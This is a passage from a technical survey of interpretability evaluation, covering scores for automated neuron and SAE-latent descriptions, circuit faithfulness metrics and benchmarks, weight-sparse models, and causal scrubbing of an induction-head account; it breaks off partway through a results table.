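The usual procedure involves three models. The subject model contains the component being explained, which can be a neuron or an SAE latent. The explainer receives passages that activate the component and writes a short description of it. The simulator receives the description and new passages, but no activations, and predicts the component's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated.

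Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts. GPT-4 then described each neuron from the 20 texts that activated it most. GPT-4 was also the simulator.

Most of the descriptions scored badly. OpenAI found that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10.

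More effort helped somewhat. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. They also rose slowly as the explainer model became more capable. But GPT-4 was still worse than humans at both writing descriptions and simulating neurons from them. The researchers reached a much higher average score, 0.718, by adjusting directions in layer 10 until the descriptions predicted them well. This method selects directions that are easy to describe, so the score doesn't measure how much of the layer's computation they cover.

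*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then checked GPT-4's most confident descriptions. Even these had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they played the causal role described.

### More examples and stronger explainers

Simulation is expensive because it requires a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper tests, including two in which a scorer model answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads the description and decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the description fits them. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer, fuzzing cost about $680 per 100,000 latents, compared with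 $18,700 for token-by-token simulation.

They then compared ways of writing descriptions for about 500 latents. Showing the explainer more examples raised the scores slightly. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were specific but missed the weaker activations, while those based on the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful. *FADE* (2025) also found that more examples and stronger explainers improve descriptions but cost more.

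In tests by Paulo and colleagues, stronger explainers stopped improving scores fairly early. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a human all scored about the same. The researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have held Claude back. Some latents are also hard to describe from any number of input examples. One latent in Gemma 2 makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern.

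Newer models have improved the descriptions further. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, the default explainer on the public feature library Neuronpedia, with two stronger models and an explainer trained for the paper. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over six layers, two in each of three language models.

| Explainer | Texts written from the description activate the feature | Description matches activating inputs | Description matches effect on output |
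|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Trained explainer | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

The trained explainer first learned from Neuronpedia's default descriptions. It then wrote several descriptions of each latent. Another model wrote texts to fit each description, and the latent's activations on those texts showed which description was best. Further training made the explainer more likely to write the better descriptions. It leads in all three columns, although its lead in the first is unsurprising because that test closely resembles the training feedback. The explainer has between 8 and 27 billion parameters, so feedback from the subject model can compensate for considerably less general capability.

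### Agents that test their own descriptions

An agent can collect the same kind of feedback for one latent at a time. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes several descriptions of a latent, writes sentences to test them, measures the latent's activation on each sentence, and accepts, rejects or revises the descriptions. One latent in Qwen3-4B had the one-shot description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The latent did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so the agent narrowed the description to "can't".

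Han and colleagues tested 120 features from three models. On average, 59% of the sentences written from the agent's descriptions strongly activated the feature, compared with 30% for one-shot descriptions. The correlation between predicted and true activations rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

Testing a description with sentences written from it can show that the description is too broad, because many of the sentences will fail to activate the feature, but it can't show that the description is too narrow. If a feature activates on all female names, every sentence written from the description "the name Lily" will activate it. This may be why the agent gained so much more on one measure than on the other. Adding more starting hypotheses also had diminishing returns. The prediction score was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen.

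*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that a revised description ranked above the original for 64 to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote it. But each original was compared with four revisions. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, the original ranked first for 37% of features, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. The four revisions probably resemble one another, which would make a revision less likely to rank first by chance. Revising may therefore still improve descriptions, but the win rates alone don't establish that it does.

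Other agents write longer descriptions where a component needs them. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the conditions that activate a neuron into groups with similar meanings and describes each group separately.

### High scores without the description

A high score is weak evidence for a description if the test passages reveal the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found such clues in three of four public scoring pipelines. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for one GPT-2 SAE, passages where the latent is active have 1.9 marks on average, and passages where it is inactive have 3.6. A rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive passages and only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

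Most of the stored passages have their strongest activation at the middle token. On these passages, always predicting the middle token gives a correlation of about 0.72, while a Llama simulator with eight billion parameters reaches 0.39 using the description.

The language models may not have used these clues. When Chen removed the clues from the marks, the accuracy of a Llama scorer hardly changed. The study also did not show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. On new passages cut at random positions, a commercial prediction model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.33 when given the right descriptions and 0.01 when given shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contain information about when a feature activates, but a score means little until someone compares it with the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

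### Running a model on activations predicted from text

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested descriptions much harder by measuring how much a model's loss rises when it runs on activations predicted from them.

They started with a transcoder for the sixth-layer MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on each token. They replaced its encoder with Llama 3 8B, which read a latent's short description and a passage of text, then rated how strongly the latent should activate on the last token. They adjusted these ratings, kept the 32 largest, and used the decoder to turn them into an output for the layer. Rating every latent on 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions.

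The transcoder alone raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on 25% of the data. When all the activations were predicted from the 32,768 written descriptions, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10 to 15% of the data. Setting the component's output to zero had a similar effect, so the descriptions together preserved hardly any more of the model's behaviour than no output at all. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

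Replacing only some of the latents didn't solve the problem. When the researchers started with the latents that had the best descriptions, the loss was only slightly lower than if they had set the same share of latents to zero. When they chose latents at random, the loss was higher than if they had set them to zero.

Even these results depended on calibration. Llama's raw ratings were high far too often, so Paulo and Belrose sorted each latent's ratings and replaced each one with the true activation value of the same rank. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, only the top thousandth of its ratings stay above zero. Without this step, the full replacement made Pythia perform as if it had barely been trained, and replacing even 20% of the latents badly damaged its performance. Calibration therefore supplies information missing from the description about how often and how strongly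 the latent activates.

Calibrating on 1,000 passages instead of 10,000 also made the loss much worse. An average latent is active on about ten of 10,000 passages, so the cut-off between active and inactive depends on about ten ratings. With 1,000 passages, it depends on about one. When the researchers calibrated to the true activations on the test passages themselves, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. They expect that calibrating on 100,000 passages would also beat zeroing, without using the test data, but the predictions would have cost too much.

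Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the descriptions for being too vague, because latents with higher detection scores produced fewer false positives. They conclude that more detailed descriptions are needed, but they did not vary the amount of detail, so the experiment doesn't show how much more detail would help. The predictor may also be partly responsible. In Chen's later test on randomly cut passages, Llama 3.1 8B reached a correlation of only 0.19, while Jev reached 0.33 with the same descriptions.

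### Why rare features are hard to predict

A description can separate active from inactive examples very well and still fail on ordinary text. Suppose a latent activates on one token in 1,000, close to the average for this transcoder. Using its description, a predictor catches 95% of the active tokens and wrongly flags 1% of the inactive ones. On a test with 100 examples of each kind, it gets 95 and 99 right, for an accuracy of 97%. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the same rates give these counts:

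| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted active | 950 | 9,990 |
| Predicted inactive | 50 | 989,010 |

Only 9% of the predicted activations are real. The correlation between prediction and truth is 0.94 on the balanced test and 0.29 on ordinary text. A predictor that used the description would make 10,040 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for one that always answered "inactive". This helps explain why zeroing is such a hard baseline to beat.

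The errors also add up across latents. A false-positive rate of 1% produces about 330 false activations per token, compared with 32 real ones. Paulo and Belrose measured a rate of about 20%, which would produce over 6,500.

The false-positive rate in the example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for nine in ten predicted activations to be real. A test with 100 inactive examples can't measure a rate that low, since a description with a 1% rate would produce no false positives on them 37% of the time. The research group EleutherAI makes a similar point about random counterexamples and suggests taking harder ones from latents with similar directions.

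Larger dictionaries need still more precise descriptions. If the number of active latents stays at 32 and the dictionary grows tenfold, the average latent activates one-tenth as often, and the same false-positive rate produces ten times as many false activations.

### Descriptions as a guide to attention

One reply is that descriptions are meant to help an analyst decide where to look, not to replace a component. Someone worried about dangerous requests can search the descriptions for "explosives", open the matching latents, and read their actual activations. A misleading description then wastes only a few minutes. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando likewise consider one-shot descriptions better suited to exploration than to robust explanation. The test by Paulo and Belrose is far too strict for this purpose.

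But a description helps an analyst only if it leads them to the right latent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found a latent that responded mainly to informal French but whose one-shot description was about technology and troubleshooting. An analyst searching the descriptions for features related to French would have missed it.

Their agent avoids this problem by searching the activations directly. It compares prompts about a topic with matched controls and picks out the latents that respond differently. In a search for features related to explosives, it found a direction that, when suppressed, made Gemma 2 less likely to refuse a dangerous request. But this kind of search requires prompts that already contain what the analyst is looking for. To find behaviour that nobody has thought to test, the analyst still has to browse the descriptions and rely on them being accurate enough to make the relevant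 latent stand out.

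## Circuits: how faithfulness changes with circuit size

Researchers look for circuits to explain how the parts of a network work together to produce an answer, which even an accurate description of every latent would not show. A circuit is a subset of components or connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour, such as choosing "Mary" over "John". It should cover every prompt of the same kind, whereas an attribution graph traces a single prompt. Effort here means the size of the circuit, which can range from nothing to the whole network.

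### Finding and testing a circuit

At the usual level of detail, the components are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects one component's output to the input of a later one. Every component receives the outputs of all earlier ones through the residual stream, so the number of edges grows much faster than the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it.

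The search starts with pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. The clean prompt might be "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Sally", so that neither "Mary" nor "John" is the better answer. The analyst scores each edge by how much the model's answer changes when that edge carries its activation from the corrupted prompt, and keeps the k highest-scoring edges. To test this circuit, the analyst runs the model on the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. If the model's output still favors "Mary" as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful.

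Scoring edges this way takes a separate run of the model for each one. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores at once from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v,

score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L,

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the rate at which the loss changes with v's input. The estimate goes wrong when the loss is flat near the clean activation but changes sharply further away. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over five inputs that blend the corrupted prompt into the clean one. This version is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

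### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known circuit by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. In their account, some heads in GPT-2 small detect that "John" appears twice. Four inhibition heads then reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

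The full circuit has 26 heads: the three name movers, the four inhibition heads, two heads that lower the model's confidence in the right answer, eight backup heads, and nine that detect the repeated name or help detect it. The circuit includes each head only at certain positions in the sentence, so it contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. It leaves every MLP in place, and GPT-2 fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism.

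Wang and colleagues measure performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Let F(C) be the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one when only the circuit C works normally and every other head outputs its average over sentences with three unrelated names. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". They set three tests:

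- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in C, where ∖K means "with K removed".
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit's faithfulness gap is 0.46, so it reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference. Every head also passes the minimality test, though some barely pass, with an effect of around 1% of the model's logit difference.

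A completeness test removes the same components from the circuit and the model, then compares the two, because a backup mechanism may have no visible effect until other components are removed. Suppose a model has two separate chains of heads, and either one alone can produce the model's full logit difference of 3. An analyst who finds only the first chain has a perfectly faithful circuit. If that chain is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference drops to 0, but the model's stays at 3 because of the second chain.

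When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name instead. They added the eight strongest of these heads to the circuit as backups. They suspect that GPT-2 learned the backups because its training randomly switched off parts of the network.

The backups did not make the circuit complete. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search built one head at a time. Removing the first two kinds revealed only small gaps between the circuit and the model. The greedy search found subsets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

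They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup heads and no heads that oppose the answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. An analyst who relied on faithfulness alone would have chosen it, even though it omits heads that GPT-2 demonstrably uses. Removing random heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, while the full circuit passed those checks.

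The incomplete circuit still led to a useful prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating both names should cause errors. When both were repeated, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was 0.4% when an extra sentence repeated only the name that was already repeated, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

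### What happens as a circuit grows

Later work usually rescales faithfulness so that circuits for different tasks are comparable:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the task score, often the logit difference, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Faithfulness is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

Hanna and colleagues plotted faithfulness (f) for circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges on six tasks in GPT-2. For the Mary and John sentences, circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8. Circuits built from either gradient method levelled off at about 0.6 when the loss was the logit difference. They levelled off because of how the methods ranked the edges, since better-chosen edges gave a more faithful circuit of the same size.

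On another task, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. Plain attribution patching found no useful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. The cause was again the ranking, though the result can look as if an explanation only works when it is nearly complete. The method ranked the crucial edge from the input to the first MLP too low, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues delete such disconnected parts, which at 100 and 200 edges removed the entire circuit. The version with integrated gradients avoided the problem by ranking the crucial edge highly.

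In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) rank attention heads without gradients. They split a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then carry the two parts through the later layers separately to see how much of each later activation comes from the deviation. A head's relevance to a later component is the size of the part from the deviation divided by the size of the part from the average. They added heads in ranked order on three tasks, and their circuits reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than circuits from attribution patching. Circuits found by hand did better than both at the same size.

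The size of a good circuit varies a lot between tasks. Hsu and colleagues' best circuits contained 0.4% of the available parts for the name task, 5.5% for choosing a year later than a given one, and 31.3% for completing the documentation of a Python function. The first figure is a share of heads at particular positions and the other two are shares of whole heads, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, a circuit with almost a third of a model's heads doesn't simplify the model much.

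An analyst can also spend more effort on the search instead of on a larger circuit. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a program to remove edges from GPT-2 on twelve behaviours, then applied it to new ones. The program always started from the 3,000 edges that attribution patching ranked highest, about 9% of the total. Keeping all 3,000 gave a faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, of between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the behaviour. For a simple logic puzzle, the program first returned 1,175 edges with a score of 0.83. After a short period of extra training, it returned a more faithful circuit about a quarter of the size, with 290 edges and a score of 0.92. A curve of faithfulness against size therefore shows only the best circuits that a particular method found, and a better method can raise the whole curve.

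### How a circuit can outperform the model

Some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. The table shows an invented model with four heads whose effects on the logit difference are additive. The analyst adds the heads to the circuit in order of the size of their effect.

| Head added | Its effect | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
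|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A | +3.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| B | +2.0 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| C | −1.5 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| D | +0.5 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

Faithfulness rises above 1, falls when the opposing head C joins the circuit, and returns to 1 when the circuit contains the whole model. Hsu and colleagues explain scores above 1 in real models the same way. In a model with many small heads, faithfulness can reach exactly 1 before the circuit includes any opposing head, so an analyst who stops there will miss part of the model's mechanism even though the circuit matches its score.

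Hanna and colleagues tested circuits on a task where the model names the category of a word, so that "diamonds, and other" leads to "gems". One version of their method found a circuit that reached full faithfulness within 2,000 edges, but circuits built from exact patching scores did not. They warn that the fully faithful circuit may have omitted important attention heads that lower the model's performance.

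### Scoring the whole curve

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that scores a method on its entire curve, so that nobody has to choose one circuit size. The name stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A method must supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to 50%, and the benchmark computes two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

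C_k is the circuit containing a fraction k of the edges, where k runs from 0 to 1. The first score, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. The second, the circuit–model distance, increases with any departure from the model's behaviour, so lower is better.

The two scores can favour different circuits. In the four-head example, adding the heads in the order A, B, C, D gives a ratio of 0.84 and a distance of 0.28. Leaving the opposing head C until last gives a ratio of 0.97 and a distance of 0.34. The second order looks like a better way to do the task but a worse account of the model, and only the distance measures the kind of fidelity that matters here.

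The table shows some of Mueller and colleagues' distances. The science questions are the harder of two sets of grade-school exam questions.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Simple multiple choice, Llama | Science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whole components, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Edges, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

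Choosing whole components does much worse because selecting a component also includes all of its outgoing edges. In Llama, the distance is also larger for the science questions than for the name task, so the harder task needed larger circuits for the same fidelity.

Random edges score 0.75. The formula gives this score if random circuits recover nothing at sizes up to half of the model's edges, because the benchmark draws a straight line from there to the complete model. Random selection therefore produces an extreme late jump in faithfulness, which the good methods avoid.

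These areas are a poor measure of circuits small enough to read. Circuits with more than 50% of the edges get half the weight in each area, and circuits with less than 1% get only one hundredth. A method whose circuits were useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% upwards would have a distance of about 0.015, as good as the best results on the name task. In GPT-2, 1% of the edges is still about 325 connections. A distance near zero therefore shows that a fairly small part of the model is enough, but not that anyone could understand that part.

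*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports a public competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the training prompts. The gains in fidelity were small where earlier methods already did well. For names in GPT-2, the best entry had a distance of 0.02, compared with 0.03 for integrated gradients. On simple multiple-choice questions in Llama, the team that dropped unstable edges got 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 for integrated gradients.

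The performance ratios were often far above 1. The combined method reached 2.43 for names in GPT-2, and integrated gradients reached 3.20 for names in Gemma 2. Averaged over all sizes, those Gemma circuits favored the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. By the definitions above, the distance for any one series of circuits must be at least the gap between its ratio and 1. The combined method's distance in GPT-2 was only 0.03, so its two scores must come from different series of circuits, one that performs far better than the model and one that behaves like it.

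### The ablation is part of the question

All these scores depend on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. As an earlier section described, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* got different scores for Wang and colleagues' circuit by switching between mean and resample ablation. The scores also depend on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5 for the model, and 3 and 1 for the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the percentages for each sentence, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gave their circuit a substantially higher score.

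Scores for individual sentences varied even more, so the circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many of those sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

A further experiment used a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so its correct circuit was known. The program calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The circuit works without this edge under resample ablation, which replaces the position information with an identical copy, but not under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three automatic methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network because researchers had compared the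 circuits they found using resample ablation with the correct circuit for zero ablation. All three methods were perfect when compared with the correct circuit for resample ablation.

The choice of ablation therefore helps define the behaviour that a circuit explains. For the name task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must contain everything that GPT-2 needs, including the parts that make it produce a name at all. If the ablated parts are instead set to their average over similar sentences, the circuit only has to explain how GPT-2 picks the right name. The paper recommends that researchers state which of these they mean, test a circuit of edges by ablating edges, and report the worst case as well as the average. This makes scores interpretable, but scores from different ablations still can't go on the same curve.

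### One circuit for several mechanisms

A circuit search averages its scores over many prompts, which assumes the model handles them all the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads what several boxes contain and then recalls the contents of one. They kept the top 5% of Llama 3.1 8B's edges.

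| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. It is mostly those two circuits combined, with 28% of its edges in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. An analyst therefore can't tell from a high score whether a circuit is one mechanism or two.

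Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or in the passive voice. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, and counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness was larger than the sampling noise. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, for recalling the first item in a list, scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item.

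Only the 7 pairs with no transfer in either direction are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. In the 86 one-way cases, one variant may need everything the other needs and more. Most of the pairs, 101 of 136, also came from entity binding. On the name task, 4 of 21 pairs failed in both directions, and none did on addition or on completing repeated sequences. But even one-way failures mean that a faithfulness score applies only to prompts much like those that produced the circuit.

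As a remedy, Rai and colleagues record which edges matter for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and find a separate circuit for each cluster. The clustering separated unrelated tasks perfectly. For the 7 pairs with no transfer, the clusters largely matched the variants, although the researchers had set the number of clusters in advance. The resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in 4 of these 7 pairs, compared with 2 for random groups. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The clusters suggest where a mechanism may change, but the analyst still has to test those hypotheses.

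### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

The methods so far assume that a more faithful circuit is a better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, except in the task about years, where they counted valid answers. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second measure.

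Four search methods were run up to 30 times each on four tasks with well-known circuits. Faithfulness measured with resample ablation misranked 15.9% of pairs from attribution patching, 24.4% from attribution patching with integrated gradients, 20.6% from a method that removes edges one at a time, and 13.2% from a method that learns which edges to keep.

Most of these errors were small. On average, the preferred circuit agreed with the model only 1 to 2 percentage points less often than the other one. Each test used 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each, so one point is about three answers out of 300, and chance must explain some of the reversals. The two measures can also differ because a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer, while a large one may leave it the same. Faithfulness is therefore unreliable for choosing between circuits that are almost equally good, and many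 of the choices in a search are between such circuits.

Faithfulness ranked circuits much less reliably under zero ablation. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by replacing some components of a known circuit with others. On the task about years, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked 53% of the pairs of these circuits, and the circuit it preferred was worse by 26 points on average. Under resampling, it misranked 4% of the same pairs. Part of this difference arises because the other measure always used resampling, so the two measures shared an ablation method only in the second comparison.

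Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced activations. Components inside a circuit still receive input from those outside it, and they may respond strangely to values that never occur together in normal use. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs whose error persisted on new prompts and restored the normal activations of some edges outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of edges that corrected the ranking on both the old and new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the places where outside signals entered was enough.

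This shows that the surrounding activations can determine which of two circuits ranks higher, but it doesn't provide a better score. The search had up to 50 attempts per pair and looked only for changes that reversed a wrong ranking, so the same procedure might reverse correct ones. Restored activations may also give a circuit information it could not compute itself. Geng and colleagues accept this last point and call the method a diagnostic. They suggest that future searches record which outside inputs a circuit depends on and test whether the sources of those inputs belong in the circuit.

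### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can try to train models to have smaller, simpler circuits. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They chose simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed level.

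At that level, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar loss on general text, and some were small enough for the researchers to follow from input to output. Comparing sizes at a fixed loss is also easier to interpret than an area under a curve, because it describes the small circuits that someone would read.

A sparser model of a given size predicts text less well, and the researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model with the same ability. Larger sparse models offered a better tradeoff between capability and circuit size, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. The smaller circuits found in sparse models also don't directly show how an existing dense model works. Gao and colleagues tried to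 connect the two by training a sparse model alongside maps to and from a dense model's activations, but they describe those results as preliminary.

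## Causal scrubbing: what refining a hypothesis gains

A circuit lists the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour, but not what each part computes. Two analysts could agree on every head in the Mary and John circuit but disagree about what the heads do, and they couldn't use a faithfulness score to settle who was right. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing to test explanations that claim both which parts matter and what they compute. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the method in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The effort here is the detail of the hypothesis, meaning how many parts of the network it covers and how narrowly it describes what each one does.

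### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

Chan and colleagues represent the network as a graph whose nodes are steps of the computation, with the loss as the last node. A hypothesis consists of a second, smaller graph and a map from its nodes to nodes of the network. Each node in the smaller graph computes a simple fact about the input. Anything in the network that the map leaves out is unimportant under the hypothesis.

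The map doesn't specify how an activation encodes its fact, so the test relies on a consequence of the hypothesis. If only one fact about an activation matters, then an activation from any other input that shares this fact should work just as well. The method makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all at once:

1. Draw a reference input x from the dataset and keep its correct answer.
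2. Start at the network's output. For each important part that feeds into it, draw another input at random from those that share that part's fact with x.
3. For all the unimportant parts that feed into it, draw one input with no restrictions and use their activations on that input.
4. Treat each input from step 2 as the new reference for its part, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into that part, back to the network's own input.
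5. Compute the output from these activations and score it against the correct answer for x.

The average score over many reference inputs is the scrubbed loss. If the hypothesis is true, it should equal the network's ordinary loss.

Suppose a network receives three digits and outputs yes if the first or second is above 3. Under the hypothesis, part A represents whether the first digit is above 3, part B represents whether the second is, and part D combines them into the output. Part C reads the third digit and doesn't affect the output. The table shows one run with the reference input (5, 1, 7), for which the right answer is yes.

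| Part | What the new input must share | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | The answer for (5, 1, 7), which is yes | (2, 8, 0) |
| A | With (2, 8, 0), a first digit of 3 or less | (1, 9, 4) |
| B | With (2, 8, 0), a second digit above 3 | (6, 5, 2) |
| C | Nothing | (0, 3, 9) |

D then combines A's activation for a first digit of 1, B's for a second digit of 5 and C's for a third digit of 9. The original input had a large first digit and a small second one, and the scrubbed run has the reverse, but the answer is still yes.

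If the analyst had wrongly put A's threshold at 6, a first digit of 5 would count as small. The method could then replace it with a 1, which could change the answer to no. Because the unmodified network always answers correctly, any error in the scrubbed run would be evidence against the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing can't test a property that only one input in the dataset has, because there is no other input to swap in. It also treats every path through the network separately, so in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Both practical limits came up in the discussion of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the post that introduced the method.

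### Five refinements of an account of induction

The researchers applied the method to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They studied induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence the same way it continued earlier in the text. For example, if "Dursley" has already appeared, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the model should predict "ley" after a second "urs".

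An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions that match. In the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so "ley" is marked with "urs". When "urs" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position marked "urs" and copies the token there, "ley". The induction head's queries and values should therefore depend only on the tokens themselves, and its keys should depend only on the previous-token head.

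*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports how much of the loss this account recovers. The researchers chose tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these tokens was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text. The scores below give the recovered loss as a percentage of this 0.053 gap. The first three columns show results for the claims about queries, keys and values tested separately, and the last shows results for all three tested together.

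| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, through their typical attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
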